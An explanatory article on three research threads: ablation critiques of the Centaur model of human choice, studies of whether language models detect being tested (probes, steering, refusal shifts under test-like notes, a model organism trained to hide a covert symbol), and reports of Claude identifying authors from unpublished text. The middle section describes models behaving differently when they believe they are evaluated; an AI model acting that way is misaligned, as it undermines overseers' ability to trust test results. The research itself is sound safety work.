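Deleting "today" from an email tests how much a classifier depends on that word. Researchers have used the same approach on a much larger scale to find out what the language model Centaur relies on when it predicts people's choices. A model may do badly on an altered prompt because it has lost information it needs or because the prompt is unusual, so the results are hard to interpret.

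### Centaur and its claim

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2025. The researchers gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw how many points they won. In others, they memorised digits, sorted shapes into categories or found their way around an underground railway.

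The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these sessions. They trained it to predict the people's responses but not the surrounding text. Given a session up to some point, Centaur assigns a probability to each response the person might give next.

The researchers held out data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the comparisons. The *Nature* article's title describes it as a foundation model "to predict and capture human cognition", but capturing cognition is a bigger claim than predicting choices. Some critics think Centaur makes its predictions by a shortcut, and others think even excellent predictions wouldn't explain how people think.

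### Scoring a predicted probability

Binz and colleagues measured error by negative log-likelihood. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made on trial i, the error over N trials is

−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Lower error is better. With two options, a model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.69 (ln 2), which is the chance level.

| Probability given to the person's actual choice | Error on that trial |
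| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.61 |
| 5% | 3.00 |

This measure penalises confident mistakes severely. A model that assigns 95% probability to its top choice on every trial, and is right on three trials out of four, has an average error of 0.79, which is worse than chance. A model can therefore score "below chance" on this measure and still guess right more often than a coin would.

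Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. These errors mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% to the choice the person made, although the averages mix experiments with different numbers of options.

### Guessing from earlier choices

People often repeat their previous choice. Suppose someone playing the slot machines presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A model that always assigns an 80% probability to a repeat has an error of 0.50, well below chance level, without any information about the payouts or even that the task involves slot machines. The rival explanation for Centaur's success is that it also relies on patterns like this in people's choices. The same kind of worry led researchers to test sentence-inference classifiers without the premise.

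Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur on four experiments. In one, people choose among 30 options, and neighbouring options have similar payoffs. Xie and Zhu removed every payoff and the explanation of the task, leaving little more than the available responses and the person's earlier choices. In another, people use several cues to make a judgement on a nine-point scale. Removing the cues left only a list of numbers. They found that Centaur still kept much of its performance.

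How much survived depends on the comparison. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) later ran Centaur on the same two experiments, giving it only the response options and earlier choices.

| | 30 options | Nine-point judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur, full prompt | 1.82 | 1.14 |
| Centaur, earlier choices only | 2.62 | 1.94 |
| Specialised model | 2.76 | 1.92 |
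| Chance | 3.40 | 2.20 |

When given only the earlier choices, Centaur lost about half of its advantage over chance in the first experiment and three-quarters in the second, so it had been using more than those choices. But it still did about as well as the specialised models, which had all the information. Oh and Gobet's tables allow this comparison for 18 experiments. Centaur with only earlier choices beat the specialised model in eight of them, though in one of those eight the specialised model did worse than chance. Beating those models is therefore poor evidence that Centaur understands the tasks.

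Predicting a person's next choice from her earlier ones can be legitimate. Someone who keeps pressing the same key has probably been winning with it, so her choices carry indirect information about the payoffs. The shortcut is still a problem for the claim about cognition, because a model can continue a sequence of key presses without representing what the person was deciding about.

### Removing or replacing the instructions

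Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, also used four experiments. They removed the instructions, replaced them with instructions that contradicted the task, or removed everything except the choices. Oh and Gobet describe the loss of accuracy from removing the instructions as small. Liu and Ding saw a fundamental limitation in how Centaur understands instructions.

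In one of their experiments, people accept or reject trees for two gardens. The trees vary in leafiness and branchiness, and people learn from points which trees suit which garden. When Oh and Gobet ran Centaur on this task without instructions, its error stayed at 0.49, compared with 0.69 for chance.

Centaur may not have needed the instructions, so this result doesn't show that it can't understand them. The description of each trial mentions the trees, the gardens and the points, and Centaur had trained on other people's sessions of the same task. A fairer test would remove the instructions from an experiment that wasn't in the training data.

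The test with contradictory instructions has a similar weakness, because the prompt still contains the choices of somebody who followed the original instructions. After twenty trials, a sensible observer who had read "always press J" would notice that this person doesn't, and would predict accordingly. Centaur's predictions would be more informative for the first few trials, before there is any behaviour to learn from.

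### Four kinds of information

Oh and Gobet divided each prompt into instructions, stimuli (what the person sees), feedback (what the person learns after choosing) and choice history. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and used eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to test the effect of removing each kind of information.

The table shows how this works in a game where people look at tarot cards and forecast fine weather (S) or rain (T). The wording is slightly simplified, and the last column gives Centaur's error.

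| Version | Opening text | One trial | Centaur's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Full instructions for the forecasting game | You see card 1 and card 2. You press S. Correct, the weather is fine. | 0.56 |
| Instructions removed | None | You see card 1 and card 2. You press S. Correct, the weather is fine. | 0.60 |
| Content masked | You will respond with S or T. | You see some cards. You press S. You get feedback. | 0.72 |
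| History only | You will respond with S or T. | You press S. | 0.72 |

Liu and Ding's most extreme version would leave only the letter S.

The main innovation is the masked version, which replaces the details of the cards and the feedback with vague words but keeps the sentences in place. Deleting the cards and the feedback also changes the prompt's layout, so a model might do worse because the layout is unfamiliar. If a model had been relying only on the layout and the earlier choices, masking should barely affect its performance.

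Oh and Gobet measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survives each change:

R = (ln k − error on the altered prompt) / (ln k − error on the original prompt)

where k is the number of options. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance. For the forecasting game without instructions, it is (0.69 − 0.60) / (0.69 − 0.56), or about 0.7.

The paper refers to both 32 and 27 experiments. Of the 46 experiments in the evaluation, 32 allow this kind of ablation. The others include memory tasks, where replacing "apple" with "a word" would remove what the person has to remember. Five of the 32 mix different kinds of response or use a continuous scale, so they have no single value of k, and R makes sense only for the remaining 27.

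Across those 27, the eight models kept an average of 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with only the history. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the earlier choices nor the layout is enough to explain the models' success.

They write in their abstract that masking destroys 75.7% of the learned information, but that figure is masking's share of the total fall in R from 1.00 to −0.26. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5%, and removing the remaining layout for 11.7%. Masking removed about 96% of what the models had learned, because R fell from 0.84 to −0.12.

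### What the average hides

These were smaller models related to Centaur, but Oh and Gobet also list Centaur's own error on every version of every experiment. Applying their formula to those rounded figures gives the last two columns below.

| Version | Eight smaller models, mean R | Centaur, mean R | Centaur, median R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Content masked | −0.12 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
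| History only | −0.26 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Centaur's averages are close to those of the smaller models, so its size makes little difference here. The medians are very different from the means because five experiments with very low scores pull the mean below zero. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept about half of its advantage over chance when the content was masked, and about a quarter when it was given only the earlier choices.

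Three of the five are versions of a game in which people pick a spaceship to fly to a planet. In one version there are four spaceships, and each trial offers two of them. The original prompt names the two on offer. The masked prompt mentions only "spaceships" and lists all four keys at the top, so it no longer shows which two are available. Guessing evenly among four keys gives an error of 1.39. Centaur's error was lower, at 1.18, but Oh and Gobet count it as far worse than chance because they still use the two-option chance level of 0.69.

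The masked prompts therefore remove more than the formula allows for, and "below chance" is misleading for these games. Oh and Gobet are right that Centaur uses the content of the experiments, since it predicts less well in nearly all of them without that content. But the earlier choices and the layout explain much of its success in many experiments, so the results are closer to Xie and Zhu's view than the average suggests.

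### Unfamiliar prompts

The training data never describes a participant as seeing "some cards" or winning "some points". A model might do badly on a prompt with this wording because it is unfamiliar, even if the prompt still contains enough information for a good prediction. The fall in accuracy would then overstate how much the model depended on the missing details.

Oh and Gobet found that in two experiments, the models predicted people's choices better when the trial descriptions were removed, leaving only the history, than when vague words replaced the details. In one of these, a slot-machine game with changing payoffs, R was 0.42 with only the history and 0.20 with the content masked. The history-only prompt contains strictly less information, so the extra words must have made the predictions worse. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models treat a phrase like "some points" as a real payoff.

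In two other experiments, removing the full instructions hurt performance less when the content was also masked. In the Iowa gambling task, where people draw cards from four decks, R was 0.87 with the content masked and 0.63 with the real wins and losses but no instructions. Without instructions, the models may have misread the wins and losses as part of some other task.

Oh and Gobet treat these four cases as exceptions that don't affect the overall ranking. In these cases, the strange wording did enough harm to outweigh the value of the extra information. It could also have done some harm in the other 23 experiments, though not enough to reverse the order, and the results don't show how much.

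There are two ways to find out. One is to train a new model on masked prompts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and measure how well it predicts people's choices. The new model's score would show how much information the masked prompts contain, but not how much of it Centaur uses.

The other way is to replace the details with realistic ones. In the forecasting game, a tester could change only the current trial's cards, from "card 1 and card 2" to "card 4", and the prompt would still look normal. If people who see card 4 usually forecast rain, Centaur's prediction should move towards rain. This meaning-changing edit tests whether Centaur uses the cards the way people do, which masking can't show.

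### Changing the order of the trials

For two experiments, Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the models' probabilities changed. In one of these experiments, 768 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent of one another and there was no feedback, so the order of earlier trials shouldn't matter. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed.

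In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between sums of money available at different times. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling produced sequences that could not have occurred, and here the predictions did change.

The odd-one-out result counts against a crude rule such as "repeat the most recent key", which would be sensitive to order. On its own, the result would also fit a model that makes no use of earlier trials. The money experiment makes that less likely, but the models may be sensitive to order there because they learned how the offers depend on the answers, because they give extra weight to recent choices, or because the impossible sequences disrupted their predictions. With only one experiment of each kind, it is hard to conclude more.

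### Simulated participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues' preprint came out before these criticisms, but some of its tests are relevant to them and don't use strange prompts. In one, Centaur played the slot-machine game by itself, with the researchers feeding its own choices back into the prompt, and won about as many points as people did. A model can't do that by continuing a sequence of key presses, because the machines change with each game and the player has to use the payoffs to find the better one. This is probably the best evidence that Centaur uses feedback, at least in this game.

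Another test used a study in which people tried to predict moves in simple economic games, made either by other people or by an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones. People in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict.

The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments it had not trained on. In one, magic carpets replaced the spaceships, and Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. Centaur also did better than the specialised model when they added a third slot machine (0.42 compared with 0.98). These results show that Centaur hadn't simply memorised particular experiments. They are weaker evidence against the shortcut, because a habit of repeating choices would also carry over from spaceships to carpets.

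Oh and Gobet's results suggest that new experiments are a much better test than new participants. On 34 familiar experiments, Centaur and a model with 0.6 billion parameters both closed 46% of the gap between chance and perfect prediction. On 15 new ones, Centaur still closed 46%, but the small model closed only 33%. A larger model with no training on psychology experiments closed 37%.

### Prediction and explanation

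Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, such as how memories fade or how a reward strengthens a habit, and that Centaur specifies none. They would therefore deny that it is a model of cognition even if further tests showed that it used all the right information. They call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

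Orr and colleagues' best argument is that a theory rules out some results that a model like Centaur could learn to predict. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but they think such a model would learn exactly that pattern if someone trained it on invented data that contained it. The result with the artificial player doesn't address this objection, which is about what the method could have learned from other data. It shows only that Centaur, having trained on data from people, predicts human behaviour.

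In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models documents describing the spaceship game but no training on people's choices. Some of these models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Models without this training could also match brain-scan data well, which weakens another argument by Binz and colleagues, that training on choices had made Centaur's internal workings more like human brain activity. A model can behave as people do but work differently, so studying it is a poor way to learn how people make choices.

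Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and a tool for developing one, which is a more modest claim than having found one. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the *Nature* version is more cautious than the preprint. So the two groups mostly disagree about whether good prediction is a useful step towards such a theory.

Oh and Gobet propose using models such as Centaur to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much their theories miss. In a large collection of choices between gambles, for example, the specialised model has an error of 0.66 and Centaur 0.43. The difference of 0.23 may overstate how much the theory has yet to explain about how people weigh up gambles. Centaur's error is 0.56 when it is given a person's earlier choices but nothing about the gambles, so 0.10 of the difference may have more to do with individual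 habits.

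## Telling a test from ordinary use

Test results show how a model will behave in ordinary use only if it behaves in much the same way during tests. A model that recognises a safety test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, or hide what it knows about dangerous chemistry. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and they call ordinary use "deployment".

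The claim that models know when they are being tested can mean three things. A model may answer correctly when someone asks whether a conversation is a test. The information may be present inside the model even when nobody asks. Or the model may behave differently because it has detected a test. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. In each case, the model may only be reacting to how test questions usually look, for example a list of four lettered options.

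### Asking models to sort transcripts

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes their collection as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model was working as an agent.

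The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a model scores three evaluation transcripts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two deployment transcripts 0.5 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

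Asking a model "Is this a test?" may make it more suspicious of everything it reads. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the question raises every score equally. Li and colleagues point out that this protection is only partial, because the question may raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human AUC on Needham's task as about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The second paper used only chat transcripts, so the figures may refer to different parts of the collection.

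Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The transcripts and questions differ from Needham's, so the figures don't measure progress since 2025.

How test-like a transcript seemed also depended on which model had written it. Six models each judged deployment transcripts from all six, and every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On a scale from 0 to 1 for test-likeness, Claude Opus transcripts averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. If a collection took its deployment transcripts mainly from Claude and its evaluation transcripts from other models, a judge could tell many of them apart by writing style. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages in each transcript didn't remove the difference.

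### Looking for the information inside the model

Because the question itself may make the model suspicious, researchers have also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answer. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B by subtracting one average from another:

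v = average activations for test examples − average activations for deployment examples

A new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) stands for the prompt's activations, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means that the prompt resembles the test examples more than the deployment examples.

The probe Nguyen and colleagues chose had an AUC of 0.816 on a separate set of test and deployment prompts. A random direction got 0.517, a classifier using only prompt length got 0.584, and one using only special-character counts got 0.598. So neither length nor the number of special characters explains the result. But a multiple-choice layout involves more than either, and they noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure. The probe also tended to misclassify users' mathematics questions that looked like benchmark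 problems.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the activations that correlates with the labels. That information may not be about testing, and the model may not use it.

### Crossing purpose with format

Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and users' chat messages, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova's March 2026 study separates purpose from format with four groups of prompts.

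| Group | Purpose | Format | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions |
| Casual test items | Evaluation | Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues |
| Casual user requests | Deployment | Casual | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |
| Reformatted user requests | Deployment | Benchmark | The ShareGPT requests, rewritten by the model DeepSeek-V3 |

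Devbunova rewrote only requests that could sensibly fit a benchmark format. To take an invented example, "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" might become "Which of the following best removes red wine from a carpet?", followed by four options.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original user requests. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of user requests from each range, giving 1,076 prompts in each group. Devbunova matched only the benchmark questions and casual user requests this way. The reformatted requests are slightly longer, and the casual test items are shorter.

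The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on the benchmark questions and casual user requests, and a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified as evaluations at layer 24. The first two rows show what we would expect from a perfect detector of purpose and a perfect detector of format.

| | Benchmark questions | Casual test items | Casual user requests | Reformatted user requests |
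| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects purpose | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detects format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's results are almost exactly what a format detector would produce, and results at the other layers were similar. An error in the rewriting at first hid part of the effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field, and with those answers included, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

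Benchmark questions also tend to be more formal than chat messages, so the probe might have been detecting formality. Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in an impersonal academic tone but left them free-form, and the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. When the requests had both a formal tone and a benchmark format, it classified 88–91% as evaluations. Format accounted for nearly all of the difference because the probe had learned to separate prompts with a rigid template from prompts without one.

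These results don't show that Llama lacks information about a prompt's purpose, and Devbunova doesn't claim that they do. Format alone separates the standard probe's two training groups almost perfectly, so the probe could learn to tell them apart without using anything else.

### What the improved probe may have learned

Training on all four groups cut the errors on reformatted requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe learned to detect purpose. The study used one model with 8 billion parameters, but a more serious weakness is that each group came from a different source.

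The casual test items all come from MuTual. An opening line from a conversation gives little or no evidence of whether someone is testing a model, and a careful reader would probably take it for ordinary chat. The probe's score of 100% on these items is therefore suspiciously high. The probe may have relied on MuTual's style or its short lines. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote all of the reformatted requests and none of the benchmark questions, so the probe could have separated the two by DeepSeek's style. Devbunova kept a fifth of the prompts for testing, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts.

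The labels are also debatable. Once someone has rewritten a request about a carpet as a multiple-choice question, most people would probably say it came from a test. The standard probe's answer is a reasonable description of the text, even though it is wrong about where the request came from. Its failure still shows that a high score from the usual training data isn't enough to establish whether a probe detects purpose or format.

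A better test would hold out whole sources. Devbunova could test the improved probe on casual items from an evaluation other than MuTual, and on user requests that people or a different model had reformatted. If the probe detects purpose, it should do about as well on these as before. If it recognises sources, its accuracy would probably drop or vary widely from source to source, because it would have no reliable basis for classifying new ones. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes on the same Llama model, the standard deviation of accuracy was about one percentage point across random splits of the data, but 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets.

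Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to avoid labeling prompts by their source. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified the model as one of those with this habit, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions and 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. When it described the conversation as not being an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that comparison.

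The researchers built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict when the symbol would appear. The best had a median AUC of only 0.66 across four sets of prompts. Another probe got 0.93 on a set of difficult reasoning problems but 0.48 on users' chats. The 0.93 is less impressive given that whether a reasoning prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. The low scores don't prove that the information is missing, because producing the symbol is a trained behavior that may not match what an ordinary model detects.

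### Format, context and model size

Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and asked them directly whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best AUC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on Needham's chats to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified nearly everything in benchmark format as an evaluation. Across the models, doing well on Needham's chats didn't predict doing well on the crossed prompts.

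In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) argue that larger models rely less on format to recognize tests. They asked six models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Phi-3 Medium, to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Another model then sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the task's format or artificial details such as made-up websites. In the models near 12 billion, about 60% did, and around 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out what the prompt's writer wanted to find out.

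Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two of the models. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. They interpret this as a shift from spotting a few telltale phrases to understanding the whole prompt.

That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. A model could use more of the words by combining many small cues, without understanding their context. It could also remember a benchmark without recognising the text's purpose. A model's explanations are an unreliable guide to what influenced it, as shown by the judges that never mentioned the dates on the texts they compared. One of the study's two datasets contrasts GSM8K with users' chats, which again differ in both format and purpose.

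Giving the crossed prompts to models of increasing size would be a more direct test. Nayan and colleagues tested models of much the same range of sizes, plus a few larger ones. Their best AUC was 0.622, which suggests that any shift towards context is far from complete at these sizes. On Needham's chats, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUC by only about 0.07, while training models to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17.

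### Adding a single cue

A simpler way to isolate a cue is to keep the request the same and add one note. In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, using 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how much adding each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points.

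| Note added to the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag saying that this is a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement that this is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

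The plain statement increased refusals of harmful requests for every combination of model and language. These refusals rose by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in the Indian languages, from 6.9% to 11.3%, so part of the effect was general caution. Another model judged the refusals, and a native speaker agreed with it much less often in Telugu than in the other Indian languages.

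The note about improving the service is a useful control because it shows how much models change when a note mentions monitoring but not safety. Mentioning the safety team raised refusals by another 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). But that note also mentions usage policies, and the model might refuse more often because of that reminder, without inferring that anyone is testing it. A note that mentioned the policies but no review would help separate these explanations.

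Nayan and colleagues' results show why such controls matter. Their 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in the original wording, 13.2% when a note said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when a note said that the situation was real. Without the last result, the drop to 13.2% would look like evidence that models behave better when they expect a test. Perhaps both notes made the request seem more serious.

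Changing several things at once makes the results even harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared test-like and everyday wording on GPT-OSS-20B. The test-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, and sometimes by more than a thousand, with little consistent gain in accuracy. But that wording also asked the model to show its work, so the model may have written more simply because it was asked to.

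### Rewording alignment tests

Alignment tests measure tendencies such as honesty or flattery, rather than ability. Rewording these tests can change a model's results, as it can on ability benchmarks, even if the model does not distinguish tests from ordinary use.

An informal project in 2026 tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models, using seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery. The experimenters ran each original prompt 20 times and each reworded version four times, so they could compare the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs. On the flattery test, rewording changed nearly every model's score by more than rerunning did. The direction of the change usually differed between models, but presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased flattery, especially in weaker models.

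With so few prompts, these results are only suggestive. Still, a researcher who adds a note about testing should also try several neutral rewordings. If those change the score just as much as the note does, the note's effect is poor evidence that the model reacted to being tested.

### Detecting, mentioning and acting

Models can recognize a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

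A model can also retain information internally when its answers are wrong. When Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts about whether a model was under evaluation, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Probes trained on the original wording still had AUCs of at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts. But the reworded prompts came from the same collection as the originals, so the probes may have relied on features of that collection that survived the rewording.

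*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six open models said on each prompt. The probes separated tests from users' chats with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but the correlation between their scores and whether a model mentioned being tested never reached 0.19. These low correlations are weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem, because at most about 6% of any model's responses showed even weak signs of awareness. With so few such responses, even a perfect relationship would give a rank correlation of only about 0.4.

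To find out whether the information affects what a model does, researchers can change the activations directly, or "steer" the model, usually by adding or subtracting a probe's direction while the model writes. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering to raise the share of responses in which the model QwQ showed awareness of a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, or to lower it to 0.8%. This shows that the direction influences what the model says about tests, but it doesn't show whether the direction influences anything else.

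Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a probe's direction and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" made it comply more often and towards "deployment" less often, each by about 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect. This is the opposite of what Garg and colleagues found, as their models refused more when told about a safety test. The probe's direction may represent something other than a belief about safety testing, such as whether the text looks like an exam question.

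A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B when it suspected a test. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. They then inserted sentences expressing one belief or the other into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. This shows that such thoughts can affect what this model does, but not how often it has them without mentioning them.

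## Naming the author of a text

A prompt can reveal who wrote it as well as what it is for. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from 125 words of her unpublished writing. Some readers got the same result with their own writing and others didn't. In November, a much larger study found that a newer model could identify who wrote more than half of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews. How models do this is still unclear. They may recognise a person's style, or work out who would be likely to write about such a subject.

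### Piper's tests

The 125 words were the start of a column about the television series *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT attributed them to Matthew Yglesias and Gemini to Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper admits that a political column narrows the set of likely authors, so she also tried texts less like her published work, including a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Opus 4.7 named her each time, though it needed about 500 words of the novel.

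Most of her controls were meant to rule out clues from her account. The model still named Kelsey Piper when she used private mode with memory switched off, when she had a friend run the tests on his computer, and when she sent the text through the API, which bypasses the chat website and its settings.

Piper also tried texts by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude failed to name them. For one friend's messages in a group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat, including Piper herself. She suspects that friends pick up one another's writing habits. One of her readers suggested instead that Claude had learned that Piper likes to ask AI models to guess authors, and so guesses her too readily. Correct guesses about her writing would be much weaker evidence of the capability if the model also answered "Kelsey Piper" for half the essays by similar writers. A tester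 could check this by giving the model many texts by such writers and counting how often it wrongly names her.

Piper claims that the model can name a person with a lot of public writing from a short new passage, without searching the internet, and that it does so by noticing "imperceptible tics in prose". Her controls are decent evidence for the first claim in her own case. The evidence for the second comes mainly from the changes of genre, but each of those texts still had a subject and a point of view that the model could have used to identify her.

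### Clues from outside the text

Another of Piper's readers couldn't reproduce her result at first. Opus 4.7 kept guessing Alexander, Yglesias and a few others, most of whom he had listed in his account's personal preferences. When he noticed this and deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. A list that included the author could just as easily lead the model to the right answer. These preferences also apply in private mode. Another user asked Claude what it knew about him, and it gave his approximate location, which the chat website had put in the system prompt.

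Patrick Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). His text described a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a sport he had hardly ever mentioned online. He cleared his preferences and changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor", and Claude still named him. He called this "a pure stylometric exercise", meaning that Claude could have identified him only by his style.

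However, his prompt also told Claude that the author had published writing, that other copies of Claude had identified him from it, and that he was running an experiment on this ability. Few people run such experiments. Stevens found that this introduction alone didn't produce his name, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it may have narrowed the candidates enough for the description to identify him. His nationality may have helped as well. One tester's Claude named Stevens immediately when told that the author was British, but not otherwise. Claude didn't need a leaked location, though, because it also named Stevens when his internet connection made him appear to be in Poland.

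Claude named Stevens in about 90% of his attempts on the first day and about 15% the next day, under what he thought were the same conditions. Even if he made only ten attempts on the second day, the chance of two or fewer successes at an unchanged 90% rate would be less than one in a million. So something must have changed, but a user of the website can't see what. Stevens pointed out that at least the date in the system prompt was different.

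In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi avoided most of these leaks by using an empty system prompt and no memory. ("Truesight" is a nickname for inferring things about an author from a text.) He gave Opus 4.7 two short messages he had written to friends, one of which mentioned a list of about 20 Finns. In 30 attempts, the model named Järviniemi 12 times and another Finnish writer 17 times. Both men belong to an online community whose members call themselves rationalists and write a lot about reasoning and AI.

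He also tried a single bland sentence about a topic that came up in a conversation with the author's mother. When Opus gave a name at all, it was most often Scott Alexander, who is popular in the same community. So the model tends to guess well-known names when it has little to go on. That tendency can't explain why it named Järviniemi or Stevens, who are much less famous, but it makes a correct guess about somebody like Alexander weak evidence that the model can identify an author from the text.

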